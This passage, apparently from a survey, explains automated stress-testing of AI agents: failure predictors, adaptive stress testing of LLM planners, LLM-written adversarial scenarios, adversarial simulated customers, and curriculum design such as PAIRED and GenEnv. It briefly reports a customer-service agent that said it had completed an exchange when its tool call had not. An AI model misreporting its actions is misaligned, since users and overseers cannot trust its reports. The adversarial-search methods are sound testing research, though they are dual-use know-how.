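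For the humanoid, the median number of runs needed to find a failure, across five agents, fell from 110,000 to 33. For agents driving a simulated car, where a failure was a collision with a wall, it fell from 1,000 to 5. The time needed to find a fall dropped by a smaller factor, from 77 hours with random testing to 70 minutes of training the predictor plus 6 minutes of searching. A simpler method, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training, took a median of 10,000 runs. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle all those poses.

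The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) depends on the difficulty of the starting condition x, and h(θ) depends on the weakness of the version θ. Suppose that a weak version falls in 20% of runs that start with its feet crossed and 2% of runs that start with its feet apart. If a later version is 1,000 times as reliable, the rates become 0.02% and 0.002%. A predictor that learned only from the weak version would greatly overestimate both rates but would still pick the harder pose. If the later version has instead adopted a new way of balancing that fails when its feet are apart, the predictor will send the search to the wrong place.

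Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when the strong agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This could be a serious limitation for agents that gain new abilities. For example, the earlier failures of the robot model that caused more harm after practice in LBJ-Bench might not have predicted well the harm it could do once it was more capable.

### What each kind of search needs

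The choice of search method depends on what the simulator allows and what the tester can measure.

| Method | How it chooses the next scenario | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Extends sequences of events that have scored well | Runs that can be repeated exactly, and a score for each run |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a model to pick a disturbance at each step | Many cheap runs, a score and careful tuning |
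| Evolutionary search | Combines and alters the scenarios that came closest to failure | Scenarios written as lists of settings, and a measure of closeness to failure |
| Fuzzing | Changes stored examples and keeps the changed versions that produce new or worse behaviour | Valid examples to start from, fast runs and some feedback |
| Learned failure predictor | Runs the scenarios in which past results suggest a failure | Records of many failures by the same agent or similar ones |

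Tree search depends on exact repetition, which can be hard to achieve. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester has to store its answers or fix its random choices. Physics engines can also make runs hard to repeat. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* reports that accumulated rounding errors made a simulated two-legged walker behave unpredictably, which limited the planner's ability to find solutions.

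One advantage of reinforcement learning is that a trained searcher can be reused. Warner and colleagues found no collisions in 2,000 random runs of the truck. They then trained a searcher on 1,000 runs, and it caused collisions in 94.6% of the next 300. When they moved the merging vehicle's target position by 5 metres in either direction, the same searcher caused a collision in all 200 further runs. But it was sensitive to the learning rate. During tuning, it caused collisions in 96% of runs at a rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.001 or 0.00005.

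A search with a high failure rate may still find little variety. Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing was prone to mode collapse, meaning it kept producing the same kind of failure. They compared it with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which they trained on the 30% of error sequences that had brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. They used the model to generate new sequences and repeated the process. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at a computing cost of about 52 cents each, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. But its collisions were more varied and required errors that were far more likely to occur. Adaptive stress testing, which is designed to find the likeliest failure, had therefore missed likelier ones, as Koren and colleagues warned could happen. Four of the diffusion model's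 nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, so only five point to a fault in the planner.

For agents that follow written instructions, fuzzing is often easier to set up, because the tester can change the words without controlling the simulator at every step. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) applies fuzzing to agents that navigate a building by following directions. A language model rewrites the objects or rooms in an instruction to change the agent's route. If the feedback suggests that the current route is close to exposing a weakness, the program makes a mild change. Otherwise, it changes the destination room to send the agent somewhere different. Evolutionary search also balances refining a promising scenario against trying a new one, but it can combine two scenarios as well, such as by taking the lighting from one and the crowd from another.

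Testers can also build a failure predictor as they go, as Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) did in *FATE-VLA*. Their method tries a varied set of scenes, learns from the results which ones look risky, and concentrates on those while keeping them diverse. On four robot models, it found up to 29.7% more failures than the methods they compared it with. This gain is much smaller than the thousandfold savings that Uesato and colleagues reported, but the two kinds of agent may offer very different room for improvement. If an agent fails in a fraction p of random runs, even a perfect search can find failures only 1/p times as fast as random testing. That limit is a factor of two for an agent that fails half the time, and 110,000 for one that fails once in 110,000 runs.

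A search can quickly find a hundred versions of one fault that may need only one repair, so speed isn't always the right goal. A failure mode is a pattern of error that recurs across different scenarios and has one cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for testing language models, is designed to find as many different failure modes as possible with a fixed number of tests. A developer with a list of faults to fix would probably prefer this, but someone deciding whether to release an agent has more reason to ask which failure is most likely.

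### Stress-testing language-model planners

Researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to cars, electric ferries and language models that plan actions, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such planners. In that study, small open models drove a car on a simulated highway by choosing among five actions, such as braking or moving to the left lane. At each step, the model received a written description of the car and surrounding traffic.

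The searcher changed this description and the rest of the prompt. It could ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove up to three of four kinds of sensor data, leave out worked examples, add noise to the measurements and shuffle the order of the details. Together these choices give

2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings,

where 15 is the number of ways to keep at least one kind of sensor data. For each setting, the model gave five answers. The researchers treated disagreement among these answers as a sign of uncertainty, and the searcher scored points for each change that increased it.

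Small changes to the prompt could have large effects. In one scene, Llama gave the same answer five times when the prompt asked for cautious driving, left out the examples and shuffled the details. When the searcher also removed the lane information, Llama's answers were spread across almost every available action.

Because there were only 240 settings, the researchers could compare a complete search with two searches limited to about 60 settings each. One limited search tried long combinations of changes and the other tried shorter ones. The table shows the share of visited settings in which the model chose at least three different actions, averaged over 20 scenes.

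| Model | Complete search | Limited search, long combinations | Limited search, shorter combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 24% | 20% | 20% |

Measured by the share of unstable settings, the search found instability no faster than chance, because a random quarter of the settings would contain, on average, the same share as the whole set. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a limited search can characterise a model efficiently. There was little room for improvement, since even a perfect search could have raised Qwen's 24% only about fourfold. A complete search was also inexpensive. The researchers estimated that covering all 20 scenes with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, would have cost about $95 in September 2025. Guided search should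 be more useful for newer models that fail less often, and in simulators with too many settings to try.

A model can also be inconsistent without being dangerous. In a scene where another vehicle was merging close by, Qwen alternated between moving left and slowing down, and either might have been safe. The searcher's score had no log-probability term, so it treated the loss of any sensor as equally likely. The study therefore shows which settings make a model inconsistent, but not which of them are likely to occur on the road. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for losing sensors that rarely fail. A search over text can also use a probability term, because a language model can calculate how likely a passage is. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one to search for likely prompts that lead models to produce unsafe text.

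Chakraborty and colleagues advise against using one model to predict another's behaviour because the planners' habits differed so much. A failure predictor trained on a substitute model may therefore miss the target model's failures. Even for the same model, results did not always carry over to new scenes. When the researchers used the most similar scene they had already searched to predict when a model would waver, their predictions scored between 45% and 88%, depending on the model and the search, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

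The largest difference from the aircraft study is that this search froze the traffic at one moment and varied only what the model was told. It could not time a series of events to cause a crash, and its scores did not capture what happened several seconds later. One version based its score on the simulator's reward for a single action, and that reward favours speed as well as avoiding collisions. When Qwen drove ten full runs with the settings this score rated best, it drove fast and crashed in some of them.

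## What changes when a language model writes the scenarios?

Most of the searches described so far chose among settings that a person had listed, such as the 240 combinations in the highway study. A language model can also write new material, such as a robot's instructions, a set of customer records, a script for the traffic around a car or the lines of an impatient caller. It also draws on background knowledge learned from text, such as the fact that a wet floor makes a robot slip, which a conventional search has to discover by trial and error.

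The simplest way to use such a model is to ask for scenarios in a single pass. A tester describes the household robot, asks for fifty dangerous situations in a kitchen, and runs them all. This is quick, but the model receives no results, so its fiftieth scenario rests on the same guesses about the robot as its first. In a closed loop, the results of earlier runs shape the next scenario:

1. The model proposes a scenario in a restricted format, such as a list of objects, positions and timed events.
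2. A program checks the proposal against the format and the validity constraint. It rejects or corrects a scenario that puts the cup inside a wall.
3. The simulator runs the agent in the scenario, and the failure check gives a verdict.
4. The program adds the scenario, the verdict and a summary of the trace, which is the step-by-step record of the run, to the model's prompt.
5. The model proposes another scenario.

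The trace can contain clues that a score leaves out. If the cup stopped 5 cm from the edge, the score records only that distance, but the trace might also show that the robot paused when a child came into view. That suggests testing a scenario in which the child appears a second later. A program can check the restricted format's list of positions and times far more easily than a paragraph of prose, but the format also limits the model to events it can express.

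Feedback can also help at step 2 by letting the model repair an invalid scenario. *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that writes road layouts and traffic for a simulator. On harder requests, the system succeeded 30% of the time without repairs and 50% with one repair attempt, but a second attempt brought no gain. On basic requests, the success rates with zero, one and two repair attempts were 90%, 80% and 90%, so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

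### What the model already knows

Background knowledge can save a search a lot of work, as Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, found when they used language models to test simulated machines. The machines had conventional controllers, not language-model agents. In one test, the model had to make a car break a speed limit of 120 within 20 seconds by choosing the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. After each run, the model received the safety margin:

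margin = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

A negative margin is a failure. Full throttle at only the first three moments produced a top speed of 119.6, a near miss with a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout produced a top speed of 120.2, a failure with a margin of −0.2.

When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, a small model, GPT-5 nano, broke the limit in nine of ten searches, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the prompt also stated the speed rule and named the throttle and brake, the model succeeded in all ten searches, after an average of 1.4 simulations. Across 21 such rules, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, matched or beat the best specialised search tools on 14. On six of them, it found a failure on the first simulation every time. A purely numerical search could do this only by luck, because it has no information before the first simulation.

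The advantage disappeared on some other rules. For one rule about a neural-network controller, random sampling found a failure in all ten searches, after an average of 38.6 simulations, while GPT-5 mini found one in only one of ten searches, each limited to 100 simulations. GPT-5 mini also found no failures in any search on two rules about gear changes. Gears change in whole steps, so the margin often stays the same when the inputs change, which gives little sign of progress.

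Extra information can even make a search less likely to succeed. On one rule about cars chasing each other, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten searches with numbered inputs but in only five when the prompt included the names and the rule. The model can also succeed quickly without this information. On another rule for the neural-network controller, it found a failure on its first try with numbered inputs, while random sampling never found one. Perhaps the model tends to try simple or extreme values, which random sampling rarely hits.

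An early comparison with fuzzing also favoured language models. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) built LLMTester, a closed loop around GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long overtaken. They compared it with MDPFuzz, a fuzzing program that makes random changes. They tested five controllers, none of which was a language model, and gave both methods the same number of runs: 3,000 for the aircraft controller and 2,000 for each of the others.

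| Controller | Failures found by MDPFuzz | Failures found by LLMTester | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 56 | 150 | 168% |
| Two-legged walker | 92 | 197 | 114% |
| Car trained by trial and error | 80 | 297 | 271% |
| Car trained to imitate a driver | 129 | 198 | 53% |
| Group of cooperating agents | 111 | 180 | 62% |

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. In the aircraft test, LLMTester found 150 failures and MDPFuzz found 56, but each set passed through 43 distinct states. In the first car test, however, LLMTester reached almost four times as many states as MDPFuzz.

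Xu and colleagues also noticed that language models tend to produce round numbers. Asked to change 1.5 slightly, a model is more likely to propose 1 or 2 than 1.7, so it can miss a failure that depends on a small adjustment. LLMTester therefore used the model to change scenarios that were far from failure and made small random changes to those that were close. In the three tests that compared this combination with the model alone, the combination found more failures and needed 5% to 56% fewer calls to the model.

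### Restarting a stalled search

Even with feedback, a model may keep rewriting a scenario that almost caused a failure. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two models to try to prevent this. GPT-5 nano, the "student", writes the scenarios, and GPT-5 mini, the "teacher", gives it new guidance when the search stagnates.

They tested the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, in scenarios with two other vehicles. Each scenario lasts 60 seconds and has six steps. For each step, it gives each of the two vehicles a speed of up to 60 mph and one of eight positions around the tested car, such as front left. Even if speeds are limited to whole numbers, there are about 2 × 10^32 possible scenarios.

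In each of 45 rounds, the student receives the last ten results and writes ten new scenarios. A program discards those with the wrong structure and moves any value that is out of range to the nearest limit. It then checks two measures of progress over the last ten runs:

- The share that ended in a collision must reach 90% or rise by at least two percentage points.
- The average time to collision must fall to 12 seconds or drop by at least one second.

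If either condition fails, the teacher writes a line of advice for the next round, such as sending one vehicle in front of the car while the other blocks its escape. The program does not report to either model which scenarios it discarded or why, although this feedback would be useful.

Ghazal and colleagues compared the system with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios in a single pass. They ran each method ten times with the tested car driving at 60 mph and ten times at about 48 mph.

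| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Collisions rated avoidable, at 60 mph | 39.8% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| Collisions rated avoidable, at 48 mph | 80.3% | 30.8% | 78.7% |

PAFOT nevertheless found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 compared with 136. A run ends when the car crashes, so quick crashes leave time for more runs. The researchers suggest that PAFOT sometimes placed a vehicle right beside the car, causing a burst of almost immediate collisions. At 60 mph its results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. ChatScene's lower collision rate is consistent with a benefit from feedback, but ChatScene also uses a different scenario format, so the comparison does not isolate that benefit.

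It's also unclear whether the teacher helped. At 60 mph, scenarios written with its guidance accounted for 77% of the collisions, but they made up 78% of the scenarios. They ended in a collision 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the student's unguided scenarios. This comparison may understate the teacher's effect, because it gave guidance only when the search had stalled. A fair test would also run the student alone for all 45 rounds.

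Teach-to-Crash produced about 409 collisions per search at 60 mph, of which about 405 counted as distinct types, compared with 236 distinct types for PAFOT and 199 for ChatScene. This measure treats two scenarios as different if even one vehicle has a different position or speed band at a single step. The student evidently produced few exact repeats, but the collisions could come from far fewer failure modes.

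The avoidability rating is also approximate. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required distance in metres is

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5,

where v is the car's speed in metres per second. That is about 57 metres at 60 mph and 37 metres at 48 mph. Ghazal and colleagues describe the rating as weak evidence of a fault that a developer could correct. Their experiments used one map and, apart from a small extra test with a second driving program, one controller.

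### Creating a difficult customer

In customer-service scenarios, a second language model usually plays the customer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" in such simulations, meaning that the simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. One remedy is to design difficult customers by hand. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) presents four kinds, who request unavailable services, digress, lose patience or send incomplete messages. StressSim, which Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio present in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), instead searches for the customer behaviour that causes a particular agent the most trouble in a particular task.

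StressSim builds its customer from three parts, all run by a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

- The goal tracker divides the customer's goal into parts, such as finding a restaurant and booking a train. After each message, it marks every part as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a customer error.
- The planner decides what the customer should do next, including what to reveal, what to ask, which tone to use and whether to make a mistake.
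- The utterance generator turns the plan into a natural message. It receives only the plan, not the earlier conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These contain general tactics and no facts about the task, so the search cannot simply rewrite the customer's goal. Each conversation receives the score

−(share of sub-tasks the agent completes) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid).

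Language-model judges count a conversation as valid if the customer pursues the assigned goal, allows progress towards it, gives all the necessary information, and behaves naturally, consistently and without undue repetition.

Suppose a task has four sub-tasks. A valid conversation scores −1 if the agent completes all four and −0.25 if it completes only one. If the customer never gives the order number, the agent may complete none, but the conversation is invalid and scores −5. The search is therefore not rewarded for making the task impossible.

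StressSim improves the instructions with a genetic search. It begins with several versions and tries each in a conversation with the agent. It keeps the best valid ones as parents, and a language model rewrites them using their scores, conversation excerpts and the reasons for any invalid behaviour. StressSim then selects the best from the new versions and their parents. It repeats this for four rounds, with up to 20 runs per task.

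Sharma and colleagues then tested the best instructions in new conversations until they had five valid ones for each of the 50 tasks in each test set. They used these conversations to estimate how often an agent would succeed in four trials out of four. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five conversations and 0 if it succeeds in fewer than four. If it succeeds in exactly four, the task scores 0.2, because only one of the five possible groups of four excludes the failure. This measure is demanding, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each trial would succeed in all four only 41% of the time.

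The table gives average scores on the retail part of τ-bench, where agents serve customers of a simulated shop, and on MultiWOZ, where they arrange things such as restaurant and train bookings. A lower score means the customer harmed the agent's performance more.

| Test set and agent | Standard customer | Most damaging hand-designed customer | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
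| τ-bench retail, Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| MultiWOZ, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ, Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |

In the retail tests, StressSim hurt the agents' performance more than any hand-designed customer did. Gemini's success rate in single conversations also fell, from 59% to 38%. But on MultiWOZ, the hand-designed customer who requests unavailable services was much harder than StressSim for all three agents. Sharma and colleagues point out that this customer's first attempts were less often valid, at 80% for GPT-5.4 nano and 84% for Kimi. That doesn't explain the result for Gemini, where 98% of first attempts were valid, and all the scores exclude invalid conversations anyway. With 20 runs per task, the search did not match a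 tactic that people had already thought of. Testers could use both StressSim and hand-designed customers, or start the search from the hand-designed ones.

Some of the failures StressSim found are clear faults. In one, a customer with a broken office chair chose a replacement and confirmed the exchange. The agent said it had made the exchange, but its tool call exchanged the chair for the same item.

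In another case, an agent booked a restaurant for Sunday, and the customer then asked, "What time after 16:45 on Monday". The customer meant a train but hadn't mentioned one. The agent cancelled the booking and made a new one for Monday. It should have asked what the customer meant, but the question was unusually unclear. The utterance generator may have contributed to the lack of clarity, because it cannot refer back to anything the plan leaves out.

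Two people checked the validity judge on 100 conversations. Their agreement with it was 0.68 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about whether the customer had supplied all the information, and the judge tended to be too strict on this point. It therefore probably excluded some fair tests rather than admitting many unfair ones.

Instructions tuned to one agent may not work on another. Those tuned to GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's retail score from 0.320 to 0.184. Neither these instructions nor those tuned to Gemini had a measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, but a search aimed at Sol cut its score from 0.296 to 0.112. A developer who changes the model should therefore repeat the search rather than reuse old scenarios.

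All of these agents ran with low reasoning effort to save money. The results may overstate how fragile they are, since at full effort they might notice an ambiguous request or recheck a tool call. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also notes that audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of the original τ-bench. Such faults can lower an agent's score regardless of the customer, so the drops in score from one customer to another are more informative than the absolute scores.

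### Repetition and familiar hazards

A language model can write a thousand scenarios that differ in wording but test the same thing. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives the example of asking a model 200 times for five exam questions. If the model has no access to its earlier answers, later batches become less and less varied. Feedback about failures can also reduce variety. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), models trained on the results of their own tests tended to settle on the single pattern that worked most often. Training several of them on different examples produced more patterns, though some had low success rates.

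A simple way to reduce repetition is to show the model its earlier scenarios. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generated safety tests for 16 agents with tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. For each agent and broad type of risk, such as leaking private information, the system lists specific harmful outcomes, then writes several tests for each. For each new test, it is given the earlier tests for the same outcome and must write a different one.

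With 30 tests per agent and type of risk, the system produced an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls. The average fell to 18.3 when the system wrote each test without seeing the others, and to 15.6 when it also lacked the list of outcomes. The full method covered about 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes as the simplest version. The sequences are predictions of what an agent would do. In a sample of runs that ended unsafely, the agent carried out the full predicted sequence 63.5% of the time.

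The comparison with an existing fixed test set was less impressive. The fixed set averaged 5.8 sequences, but it had only 429 tests, while SIRAJ had 1,920. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6. SIRAJ's main advantage over a fixed list was therefore that it could keep writing new tests without many repeats.

A varied set of scenarios can still consist of familiar hazards. A model asked for kitchen dangers will probably suggest knives, fires and wet floors, because people often write about them. It may be less likely to suggest a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. The agents tested on LBJ-Bench rarely mentioned the danger in scenes of this kind. If the scenario writer and the tested agent come from similar models, they may miss the same hazards. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Accident records and random variation are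 useful additions because they don't depend on which hazards a model tends to suggest.

### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Using language models lets developers read the reasons behind a test. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a model compares a navigation agent's successful and failed runs, proposes a weakness, briefly explains its reasoning, and writes a small program to measure the weakness. A convincing explanation can be wrong, so the system keeps the idea only if the measurement reliably predicts failure and adds something to the weaknesses already found.

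Language models take longer and cost more to propose scenarios. In the car tests by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, each step took an average of 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini and 11 seconds with GPT-5 nano, and the whole evaluation cost around $100. On one rule about engine and road speed, GPT-5 mini needed an average of 4.7 simulations, compared with 6.2 for the best specialised tool and 251 for random sampling. If most of the 82 seconds is spent writing the proposal, GPT-5 mini would be faster overall than random sampling when each simulation takes more than about 1.6 seconds. It would be faster than the specialised tool only if each simulation took more than four minutes, ignoring that tool's own computing time.

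Running language-model agents is often slow and expensive, which makes the cost of choosing a scenario carefully easier to justify. But the cost adds up when every task needs its own search. At 20 runs for each of 50 tasks, StressSim needs up to 1,000 conversations per agent and test set before the final measurement begins. Neither Ghazal and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues report what their searches cost, so it's hard to tell whether spending the same money on random variation or conventional search would have found more failures.

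## How are generated scenarios ordered into a curriculum?

A searcher rewarded only for making the agent fail can settle on scenarios in which no agent could succeed. These are useless for training, because an agent learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, and every attempt at an impossible scenario fails.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adversary that always picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed, so the car inevitably loses traction. Every way of driving then scores equally badly. A car trained only in such storms doesn't learn to drive in good weather either.

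In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary twisted its joints. They first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then gradually raised the limit until the two were equal. At full strength, an adversary that aimed only to lower the robot's reward drove that reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

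A curriculum avoids this by matching scenario difficulty to the agent's current ability. To build one automatically, a developer needs a score that is low for both easy and impossible scenarios.

### A game between a generator and a learner

Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, but doesn't specify which values to use or how often. A generator picks the values, the learner trains in the resulting scenarios, and the generator uses the learner's results to pick the next values.

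This amounts to a game with two players. The learner always tries to earn as much reward as it can, so what distinguishes one method from another is the generator's objective:

| What the generator tries to maximise | Scenarios it tends to produce |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every scenario earns it the same score | Random ones |
| The learner's losses | Impossible ones |
| Regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the learner's | Hard but solvable ones |
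| Learnability, which peaks when the learner succeeds half the time | Ones the learner sometimes solves |

The first row is domain randomisation. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes it as the special case in which the generator's objective is a constant.

Regret is hard to calculate because nobody knows the best achievable result in most scenarios. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same scenarios as the learner, or protagonist. Their method is called PAIRED. If U(A, θ) is the antagonist's reward in scenario θ and U(P, θ) is the protagonist's, then

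regret(θ) ≈ U(A, θ) − U(P, θ).

The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt every scenario several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's highest. The generator and the antagonist are rewarded for widening this gap, and the protagonist for narrowing it. If a scenario is impossible, both agents get nothing, so the gap is zero and the generator gets no reward for producing it.

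Rewarding the generator for the gap also leads it to start with easy scenarios, provided that faster solutions earn more. Suppose the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, while the protagonist fails in both. The gap is larger in the short maze, so the generator earns more for producing it. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, that gap closes and the generator has to make longer ones.

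Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a failure-only adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

If the players reach an equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist cooperate perfectly, the protagonist's largest regret is guaranteed to be as small as any agent could make it. If success is also always clearly better than failure, and a single strategy can succeed in every solvable scenario, the protagonist will succeed in all of those scenarios too. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that real training may never reach such an equilibrium.

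### Replaying high-regret scenarios

PAIRED has to train three models at once. A cheaper method, prioritised level replay, generates scenarios at random, estimates the learner's regret in each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store for repeated practice. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the chance of replaying a stored scenario i as a mixture of two terms:

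P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (priority of i) + ρ × (staleness of i).

Priority depends on the scenario's rank by estimated regret. In a common version, priority is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where a smaller β concentrates practice on the top ranks. Staleness is proportional to the time since the learner last played the scenario. Staleness matters because the stored regret estimate is based on an older version of the learner.

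With three stored scenarios and β = 1, the priorities are 55%, 27% and 18%. If the learner last played the first two scenarios one round ago and the third eight rounds ago, the staleness terms are 10%, 10% and 80%. With a staleness weight of ρ = 0.3, the replay probabilities are about 41%, 22% and 37%, so the lowest-ranked scenario is likely to be replayed soon.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proposes training the learner only on replayed scenarios. The learner still attempts each new random scenario, but only so that the program can score it. Training on random scenarios can improve performance in typical conditions at the expense of the worst cases, and the paper concludes that leaving them out makes the learner more robust, even though it trains on less data. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to high-scoring scenarios, such as moving one wall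 of a maze, instead of relying on random generation to produce similar ones.

### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, argue for a simpler score that needs no estimate of the best achievable result. If the learner succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a scenario, then

learnability = p × (1 − p).

The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The table below compares the household robot's scores when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

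| Scenario | Success rate | Best achievable | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the shelf is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered: the table is empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved: the table is crowded | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never solved: a child runs past | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that maximises the failure rate would choose the impossible scenario as readily as the one with the child. Regret and learnability both rule out the impossible and mastered scenarios, but regret ranks the scenario with the child first because the robot has the most to gain there, while learnability ranks it last because the robot has no successes to learn from yet.

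Rutherford and colleagues tested learnability by training simulated robots to find their way past obstacles. At regular intervals, their method runs the current agent in thousands of random scenarios and stores those with the highest learnability. By default, half of each training batch comes from this store and half from new random scenarios.

They then sampled 10,000 solvable scenarios and compared how each method's agents did in the ones those agents found hardest. For a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole sample, but the agents trained for learnability did better in their worst scenarios. The only method that matched them was an idealised one that removed every impossible scenario and scored the rest by failure rate. Scoring by failure rate did poorly when impossible scenarios were left in, which suggests that seeking failure does poorly mainly because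 it selects scenarios that can't be solved.

### Why the learning signal peaks at one half

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to favour scenarios that the agent solves half the time. The derivation is for a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more or less likely depending on how much better or worse the result was than expected.

Let the reward r be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the expected reward is p. The surprise r − p has two possible values:

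- With probability p the agent succeeds, and the surprise is 1 − p.
- With probability 1 − p the agent fails, and the surprise is −p.

The average squared surprise is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

The squared size of the agent's update is proportional to this quantity, up to constant factors, if the rest of the update is about as large after a success as after a failure.

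| Success rate | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 0.09 |
| One hundredth | 0.0099 |

A scenario that the agent solves half the time thus gives about 25 times the signal of one it solves once in a hundred attempts. The formula is symmetric, so a scenario that the agent solves 99 times in a hundred gives the same weak signal.

Many language-model agents train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. A group of eight attempts will have mixed results 99% of the time if the agent's success rate is one half, 57% if it is one tenth and 8% if it is one hundredth.

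High learnability doesn't always mean the agent has something useful to learn. If success depends on a coin toss, p stays at one half and learnability stays at its maximum, however long the agent practises. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to simulators in which the same actions always have the same result, and suggest that the variance of rewards could replace learnability where success isn't all or nothing.

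### GenEnv, step by step

The methods so far came from mazes and simple robots, but their ideas have moved to language models. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that regret serves the same purpose in building environments that learnability serves in generating tasks. GenEnv applies the second idea to agents that use tools. Its generator and its agent both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In each round:

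1. The generator writes a batch of n tasks, often variations on one theme. Each comes with a way to check the result, such as a program or a reference answer.
2. The agent attempts the tasks, and the check scores each attempt.
3. The program calculates the measured success rate, p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of successes.
4. The generator receives the reward exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where β controls how sharply the reward falls as p̂ moves away from one half.
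5. GRPO updates the agent to make successful attempts more likely.
6. The program sets aside any batch with a success rate outside 40–60% and trains the generator to write more tasks like the remaining ones, giving higher-reward batches more weight.
7. The agent's well-formed runs join one growing pool of training data, and the weighted tasks join another for the generator.

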